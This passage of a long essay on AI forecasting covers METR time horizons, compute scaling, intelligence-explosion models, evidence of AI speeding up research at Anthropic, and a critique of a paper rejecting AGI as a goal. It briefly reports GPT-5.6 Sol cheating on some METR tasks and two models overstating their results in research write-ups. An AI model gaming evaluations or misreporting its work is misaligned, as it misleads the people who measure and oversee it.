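| 40 hours (probably 50%), November 2026 | Working month | 2.1 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 40 hours (probably 50%), November 2026 | Working year | 5.6 | 23 months | 40 months |

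At the faster pace, AI would complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability in spring 2028 and year-long ones in mid-2029. At the slower pace, it would reach these points in autumn 2029 and autumn 2031. It would complete tasks that take a working year with 50% reliability between autumn 2028 and early 2030, depending on the pace. Most of these dates fall close to 2030, which is why many people find the argument hard to dismiss.

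### What has to keep growing until 2030

The measured trends will continue only while their causes do, and in 2025 Benjamin Todd identified four. Companies train larger base models on more text, and they teach the models to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They also let models think for longer about each question, and they build software that lets models use tools and work through projects in many steps.

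More computing power and better algorithms contributed to all four. Todd estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, and that better algorithms made each unit of it about three times as effective each year. Together, these multiplied "effective" computing power by about 12 a year. Five years at that rate gives a factor of about 250,000, close to Todd's estimate that a model trained around 2028 could have 300,000 times the effective computing power of GPT-4. He expected such models to have expert knowledge in every field and to complete projects of several weeks by themselves.

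Todd thought there was enough text for a training run of that size. Reinforcement learning also lets models produce their own data. For example, a model attempts many mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and the correct solutions become training data for the next model.

Spending is harder to increase. A training run on that scale would cost about $10 billion, which the largest technology companies can afford. But the best chips improve by only about 35% a year, so if the price per chip stays the same, quadrupling computing power each year requires nearly tripling spending each year. At that rate, a $10 billion run in 2028 would lead to one costing about $90 billion in 2030 and nearly $800 billion in 2032. The research workforce cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long either. Todd concluded that AGI will probably arrive by around 2030 or else progress will slow significantly,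 though he allowed for outcomes in between.

Todd's argument implies that the chance of AGI each year is relatively high until about 2030 and lower afterwards. It does not make arrival by 2030 certain. He also described a future in which AI never becomes good at vague, long-running work that depends on a lot of context, and remains a tool.

The slowdown might be milder than the choice between AGI and stagnation suggests. If computing power for training grows by only 35% a year after 2030 while algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective computing power would grow about fourfold a year instead of twelvefold. On a logarithmic scale that is a little over half the old pace, so a doubling time of four months would become about seven months. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. Even so, someone who expected a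 year-long horizon in 2030 and did not get it might have to wait a few more years rather than decades.

The present pace is less certain to last until then. The horizon grew about 3.3-fold a year when it doubled every seven months and now grows about tenfold, without a comparable change in the growth of computing power. Reinforcement learning probably provided much of the extra speed, and it was cheap at first. DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on this stage of training R1, so a richer company could do a thousand times as much for $1 billion. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does, and the doubling time might return to seven months. Some forecasters expected this slowdown to begin in 2026, but METR's November results show no sign of it yet.

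A lack of revenue has not held the companies back so far. Todd calculated that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. In the same period, the price of renting AI chips rose 30% in four months, after previously falling about 30% a year for years. A shortage of chips may therefore limit growth before a shortage of money does.

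### The tasks are mostly software

METR draws most of its tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each task has a clear goal that a program can check. Most jobs are messier because they involve working with other people and pursuing goals that can't be scored automatically. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration also focus heavily on programming and mathematics.

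METR replies that it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with horizons of different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the trends run in parallel, even large differences in horizon mean fairly short delays. At one doubling every four months, a field with a horizon ten times shorter would be 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months, behind, and a field with a horizon a thousand times shorter would be about 40 months behind.

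But parallel growth is a large assumption, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers. For its November update, METR tested models on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

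Even so, the models are improving at such work. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But few such tasks exist, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. A forecaster can reasonably extend the trend for software, but has no doubling time to extend for judgement. Models also still fall short on ordinary work inside AI organisations, as Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and Hong (2026) finds in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

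### The test is running out of long tasks

Models become harder to measure as they improve. METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had to estimate how long the others take.

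The margins of error are wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that range are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at the faster pace. METR also could not give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

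The longer tasks in the November update should help, but most of their human times are estimates too. Errors in the human times affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with these uncertainties included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An error that large is about 1.2 doublings and would shift the dates in the table by five months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one.

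Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested. If so, these people's fast times would make hard tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and recent models would have improved faster than the graph suggests.

### No agreed horizon equals AGI

Even if time horizons were measured perfectly, we would not know how long a horizon AGI needs. Kokotajlo's target of one year of human work was only for an Automated Coder. Moving the target from a working month to a working year adds 3.6 doublings, which would take 14 months at the faster pace and 25 at the slower one.

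The success rate matters at least as much. An AI that succeeds at 80% of its tasks would get through ten in a row only about 11% of the time, if its failures were independent and nobody corrected them. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately. But extending the logistic curve from GPT-5's two published horizons puts its 99% horizon at roughly half a minute, eight doublings below its 50% horizon. At one doubling every four months, 99% reliability would arrive nearly three years after 50% reliability on tasks of the same length. The curve may be wrong that far out, where a few faulty tasks could change the estimate, but the forecast date for a job that tolerates few mistakes should still be later than the headline horizon suggests.

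Some forecasters think long tasks will prove easier than this arithmetic implies. As Todd describes their reasoning, an AI that has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. The horizon would then grow faster than exponentially. A commenter on his essay objects that a junior programmer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks with little supervision can't necessarily guide a project of a million lines of code for years. The objection is a good one, since long projects often require different skills.

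### How much AI 2027 depended on a faster curve

The original timelines model behind *AI 2027* gave considerable weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a critique that showed how much the early dates depended on this assumption.

If the first doubling in the worked example takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, *n* doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months. The horizon then grows from 3 hours 6 minutes to a working year in 25 months instead of 37, and it becomes infinite after 40 months. If it had started at three seconds, it would still become infinite after 40 months, so a model of this kind can give an early date almost regardless of what AI can do today.

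There is a reasonable argument for some upward bend. People can work on a project for as long as it takes, so an AI that matched them at every length of task would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. But this argument doesn't show when the bend would begin or how sharp it would be, and the date depends on both.

The data offer little support for such a steep curve. METR found that a plain exponential fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. In the discussion that tdo started, one commenter pointed out that the *AI 2027* curve required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes that August. The best models were still short of four hours the following spring. Dropping the assumption of a steeper curve weakens the case for 2027 more than the case for around 2030, because plain doubling every four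 months still brings year-long software tasks within reach, at 80% reliability, in 2029.

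## The argument from human-level AI to superintelligence

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published the argument behind most forecasts of superintelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

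The argument starts with a machine that already beats people at everything, without explaining how anyone would build it. It also doesn't establish how long each redesign would take. If each improvement were small and much harder to find than the last, the intelligence explosion could take centuries. Today's forecasters start instead with AI that is good at one job, AI research, and estimate the pace with equations and measurements.

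### Coding, then research taste, then self-improvement

The AI Futures Model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over the coding at an AI company until the company has an Automated Coder, while people still decide which experiments to run. In the second, AI acquires research taste, until a Superhuman AI Researcher can replace those people too. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers.

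The same loop runs through all three stages. An AI's skill at coding and research depends on its effective compute, which grows with better software as well as more chips. Better AI adds to the company's research effort, which also depends on its human staff and on the chips available for experiments. More effort improves the software faster, which raises effective compute again. But good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which slows the loop.

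Automating coding alone has a limited effect, because the company still has to wait for people to choose experiments and for chips to run them. Research taste matters more, since a researcher who chooses better experiments learns more from the same chips. In the third stage, progress accelerates only if the AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

The model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Lifland and colleagues admitted in August 2026 that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two alternatives, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer coding uplift. A simple version assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every *d* months, starting from an uplift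 of *u*:

uplift after *t* months = 1 + (*u* − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1. That part then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. But the starting point is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put theirs at 4 in April. The wait for an Automated Coder would be about 33 months from a starting uplift of 1.2 and 13 months from 4.

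The other large change in August made very fast progress less likely in the forecast. A company must train a new model to benefit from a better training algorithm. The revised forecasting model simulates that training run, so the benefits of a discovery arrive later.

### When self-improvement accelerates

The second gap in Good's argument is whether AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose AI does all the research, and let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Reaching a quality of *Q* then takes total effort proportional to *Q*^(1/*r*), so each doubling of quality needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before.

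If research effort per month grows in proportion to software quality, the AI researchers get twice as much done per month each time software quality doubles. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| Returns to effort, *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
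|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 13 months | 17 months |
| 1 | The same | 20 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 40 months | 18 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. At *r* = 1.5 the formula gives infinite quality after 19 months. That is impossible, so *r* must fall as software approaches whatever limits physics and mathematics set. An explosion could therefore begin but stop before it reached superintelligence.

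Nobody has measured *r* for automated research at a leading company. Estimates come mostly from past software progress, when people did the research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. That range includes both slowing and explosive progress.

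The simple formula also assumes a fixed link between better software and more research effort. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If labour is proportional to software quality raised to the power *a*, and effort to labour raised to the power *b*, the loop accelerates when *a* × *b* × *r* exceeds 1.

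The second step can change the outcome. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that research progress grows roughly as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so *b* is 0.55 if the supply of chips stays fixed. With *a* = 1, *r* would then have to exceed 1.8 for progress to accelerate, and the accelerating case in the table would slow instead. But better software might make AI researchers cleverer as well as more numerous. If that raised *a* to 2, an *r* of 1.5 would again be enough.

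### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

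Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

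When METR included models from other developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also make the later pace look more impressive.

Mowshowitz thinks the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. METR also had scores for models that only Anthropic's staff could use. Including those scores makes a single jump fit less well and a lasting acceleration more plausible.

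METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

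Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

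METR's past criticism of Anthropic is some reason to trust its judgement anyway. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. Brinsa reports that in the public version of its August report, the company said AI had sped up its work considerably but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

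Even so, AI was mostly helping people to do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". Much of the speed-up therefore seems to come from the first stage of the AI Futures Model, the automation of coding. Automating research taste could add a great deal to the speed-up, or it could prove harder than automating coding.

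### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

METR's doubling also reflects causes other than AI, so Lifland and colleagues combined it with the 80% share to get 1.7 for AI alone. Two calculations give about that number. If AI caused 80% of the increase in the benchmark trend, its effect is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. If it caused 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its effect is 2^0.8, or 1.74.

Speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much bigger change than a labour uplift of 1.7. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains labour uplift with a thought experiment. A company has a fourfold uplift if its AI is as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast without tiring, in meetings and thinking as well as coding.

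Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why overall progress grows so much less than labour. Part of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which faster researchers don't speed up. Doubling the overall pace therefore requires software to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Software progress depends on chips for experiments as well as on labour. If the two matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so the labour uplift must be the square of the software speed-up.

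Cotra estimates that the labour uplift must be 4 to 9 when the acceleration begins, a range that allows for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. The uplift must then keep growing, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. She roughly estimates that Anthropic's uplift today is 10. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 12 on average in informal Slack polls, but METR regards those polls as very loose evidence.

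Under the same assumptions, a labour uplift of 1.7 would make software progress about 30% faster and overall progress only 15–20% faster. Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 would take a labour uplift of about 4.2 to 5.8, even before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

An estimate based on how much code engineers write gives a smaller gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In a standard economic model, eight times as much code then makes each researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive.

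Kwa finds that this result barely changes when he varies how easily coding can replace other research work. The quality of the code matters more. In an earlier METR trial, developers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the researcher uplift is around 2. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, which makes research about 1.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. Overall progress speeds up by less because training compute doesn't grow any faster.

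Kwa's figure is for the spring and Cotra's is for the autumn, so both could be right if uplift grew quickly over the summer. The gap may also come from Cotra's method, which works backwards from METR's estimate of the acceleration, so any error in that estimate also affects Cotra's figure.

For their main forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7 figure. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September. When they also required AI's effect to have been only 1.2 in May, the remaining histories had slower growth, so the forecast moved later.

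This kind of filtering depends on the model including the true cause of the acceleration. If much of the acceleration came from something the filter doesn't check, such as extra chips for experiments, the filter keeps histories that reach the right number through the wrong cause.

### How much of the acceleration came from chips

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but AI companies also use chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips, because otherwise they would have had more ideas than they could test.

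If labour and experiment compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the resulting speed-up under Greenblatt's formula. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% reduces AI's share of the acceleration to 44%. AI would then multiply the pace of progress by 2^0.44, or about 1.36, instead of 1.7.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's essay, quotes an Anthropic researcher who felt "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". It also describes the argument's weak point, which is Tadepalli's assumption that extra chips cost no more than the first ones. A company short of chips would add fewer, so AI would deserve more of the credit. For AI's share to reach 80%, however, the cost of extra research compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling.

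The disagreement is partly about how to divide credit between chips and AI, because the extra chips may have been worth buying only after AI had made the researchers faster. But it affects the forecasts, because if faster progress requires more chips at every step, self-improvement can go only as fast as companies can obtain them.

### Evidence from other companies and from tests

Google DeepMind used AI for much of the same work but had different results. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and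 investment.

A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, appeared to disagree, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The statements may be compatible, because if ideas are getting harder to find, a company could need a lot of help from AI just to keep progressing at its old rate. Kavukcuoglu did not quantify the effect, so the October report is the stronger evidence, and it suggests that Anthropic's acceleration is not yet typical.

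In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May.

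OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and at 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. OpenAI does not expect its overall progress to speed up as much as these measures do.

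AI models have done worse on tests of original research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

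*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results are consistent with Newsroom America's report that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

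These failures are hard to reconcile with the simulated histories in which AI had a median researcher's taste by September. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better than the ones Epoch AI tested, or AI may speed up research mainly by letting people test more of their own ideas, as several Anthropic researchers described. In the second case, the acceleration is real, but the second stage has further to go than the filtered forecasts assume.

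### The shortage of chips

The most common objection to an intelligence explosion is that millions of automated researchers would still have to share a limited number of chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between labour and chips is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits research however much labour a company adds.

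The limit depends heavily on the elasticity. If labour and chips start out equally important, unlimited labour could at most double research effort at an elasticity of 0.5, increase it about fivefold at 0.7, or increase it about sixteenfold at 0.8. At an elasticity of 1, which Cotra's calculation assumes, there is no limit.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that labour can replace chips more easily in AI research than economists' estimates suggest. A good researcher can stop a failing experiment early or answer the same question with a smaller one. AI can also make code run faster, which frees chips for other work. Tom's Hardware reports that on an Anthropic test of speeding up training code, models achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. Gains in practice would be smaller, because engineers have already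 optimised the code for the largest training runs.

METR's findings are evidence against the lowest elasticities. On Cotra's assumptions, a doubling of overall progress means that software improved 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is already more than an elasticity of 0.5 allows with a fixed supply of chips. But if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic greatly expanded its experiments, the supply was not fixed and the comparison does not hold.

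Davidson accepts that the most extreme version of the objection now looks weaker, but still finds it very plausible that a shortage of chips would cap progress at several times today's pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is only weak support for the theory, because Anthropic redacted the analysis and a company can avoid a bottleneck for a year by buying more chips.

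### The time that experiments take

Some research takes a fixed amount of time however clever the researchers are. If every new generation of AI needed a three-month training run, there could be at most four successive generations a year. The AI Futures Project tried to account for this in its August revision.

However, a company can improve a model without training a new one from scratch. It can continue training the existing model with reinforcement learning or give it better tools. It can also run many small experiments at once before choosing what to include in the next large training run. Each generation could then be a bigger improvement than before, even if generations arrived no faster.

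This works only if small experiments predict what happens in large ones. Davidson warns that much algorithmic progress may come from methods that work only at a larger scale. If so, a company would not discover them until it had the computing power to use them, and a software-only explosion would be slower. METR's failure to find a bottleneck is weak evidence against this concern, but METR looked only twelve months ahead, and a bottleneck could still appear later.

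### Ideas that get harder to find

Even with enough chips and time, self-improvement slows down if *r* is too low. The history of software is weak evidence about *r*, because the number of human researchers grew as ideas became harder to find. Progress could therefore have stayed steady despite steeply diminishing returns.

Davidson thinks Anthropic's acceleration has made an intelligence explosion somewhat more likely, whether or not AI caused it. If AI did cause it, better models supply more research labour than he had expected. If it didn't, the same research effort has produced more progress than he had expected, which suggests a higher *r*. A sceptic can avoid both conclusions only by showing that some other input, such as hiring or experiment compute, also grew faster, as Tadepalli does for part of the acceleration.

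Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, and thinks "it could still go either way". Progress could also become much faster for a while without an explosion, because automation would add a huge amount of research labour at once. If returns were as low as *r* = 0.7 and the first doubling took four months, software would become 32 times better in a little over three years.

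## The objection that human intelligence is not general

Forecasts of AGI and superintelligence both measure machines against people. In the February 2026 paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue that this is a mistake, because people are specialists who believe they are generalists. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. He now chairs AMI Labs, a company working on an alternative to language models.

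### The argument against AGI as a goal

The argument starts from how people define AGI. Most definitions refer to humans, either to the skills of an educated adult or to the work that employers pay people to do. These definitions describe a general intelligence only if human intelligence is general.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general. Evolution shaped people to survive in the physical world, so walking and seeing feel easy to us while chess feels hard. Computers find chess easier than walking or seeing, a pattern called Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but it is not difficult to write a program that easily beats him. On this view, Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive Manyika,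 LeCun points out that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess.

People call humans general for two reasons. The first is that an ordinary educated person can do many different things, but the paper argues that the same person can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can train for almost any speciality, from medicine to plumbing. The paper argues that they do this well only within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for, and that we overlook tasks outside that range because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

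The next premise is that nothing could be truly general. One argument for it uses the No Free Lunch theorem, a result in the mathematics of learning that no single method works best on every problem. Another is that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each.

They conclude that AGI is a poor goal because true generality is impossible and human intelligence, which some definitions use as the standard, isn't general. They also think that copying humans is too modest an aim, since there are many valuable tasks that people can't do at all.

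### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

The paper proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task they can do, as well as learn useful tasks beyond human ability. It would not need all these skills at once. The measure of progress is how quickly a system learns new tasks.

The paper doesn't set out a test. One would need a task that is new to the system, a pass mark such as the best human score, and a measure of how much learning it takes to reach that mark. The choice of measure can reverse the result. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any human. It learned in much less time than a person would need, but it played millions of games against itself, whereas someone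 who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish only about 180,000. People therefore learn faster than AlphaGo Zero if learning is measured in games rather than days.

LeCun sometimes uses a stricter standard. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he thinks a system shows real intelligence when it solves new problems without any prior training. AlphaGo Zero would fail that test because it needed three days of practice.

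The paper leaves open which tasks count as useful, and suggests economic value or social agreement as possible standards. It also criticises OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks. But "any task humans can do" is an ever-growing list too. A tester could avoid this problem by trying the system on a random sample of tasks, but that would also work for OpenAI's definition.

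The paper predicts that specialised systems will outperform general ones. Its main example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes because its designers built it for that one job. The paper considers it unlikely that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either. It allows an exception for a system that specialises internally by sending each question to a different part of its network, as some large models already do. This is a large concession, because a single product could then do nearly everything its users asked, which is what most people mean by AGI, and still count as a collection of specialists.

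### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

The theorem is easiest to state for sorting things into categories. A learner sees the correct labels of some items and has to guess the labels of the rest. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short proof of this version. If every possible way of labelling the items is equally likely and there are *k* possible labels, every learner has the same expected accuracy on the unseen items:

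expected accuracy = 1/*k*

With two possible labels, that is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The proof is that whatever labels the learner has seen, the labellings that fit them give each unseen item every possible label equally often, so the examples contain no information about that item's label.

Suppose there are four mushrooms, each edible or poisonous. A learner finds out that the first two are edible and must guess the other two. The table gives the number of correct guesses for three learners. The cautious learner assumes that new mushrooms are the opposite of the old ones.

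| True labels of mushrooms 3 and 4 | Ordinary learner guesses edible, edible | Cautious learner guesses poisonous, poisonous | Mixed learner guesses edible, poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edible, edible | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Edible, poisonous | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Poisonous, edible | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Poisonous, poisonous | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each learner gets one of the two right on average. A cleverer method would not raise this average, because it would lose in some rows whatever it gained in others.

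### The world is not a random draw

The averages in the table are equal only because each row counts equally. Suppose instead that similar mushrooms usually have the same label, so that the first row has a probability of 70% and the other three have 10% each. The ordinary learner now gets 80% of its guesses right, the mixed learner 50% and the cautious learner 20%. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the labellings are not equally likely.

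Lattimore and Hutter show that the assumption of equal likelihood is strange. If the sky had been blue every day for 1,000 years, a learner who accepted the assumption would think it as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, by a general method or a specialised one. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a specialised method unless that method builds in some knowledge of its problem. A general method can also build in some knowledge, namely that the world has patterns.

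Experiments can partly answer how much of the world has patterns. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure patterns by compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million ones is therefore simple, while the results of a million coin tosses usually have no description much shorter than the full list. Fewer than one in a million random strings can be compressed by 21 bits or more, yet Goldblum and colleagues greatly compressed the labels in a varied set of real datasets.

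They also tested whether a learner designed for one field could work in another. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements to look like pictures, then gave them to networks designed to recognise images. The tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph, but the networks still learned from them, and the researchers could prove limits on how badly the networks would do on new examples. This worked because the networks are biased towards simple patterns, which turn up in many fields. Even untrained language models with random settings had this bias.

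The history of AI supports the same conclusion. Researchers used to design separate methods for images, speech and text, but most now use one design, the transformer, for all three. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that a transformer trained on proteins still beats one trained on everything. That may be true, but it is a claim about efficiency, which the theorem doesn't establish.

The argument about energy has a similar weakness, because it treats the energy needed for each task as separate. A person who learns arithmetic can use it in cooking, accounting and physics without learning it three times. The paper accepts that learning several tasks together helps when they have a common structure, but warns that it can hurt when they compete for space in the network. Researchers have to test each set of tasks to find out which effect is larger.

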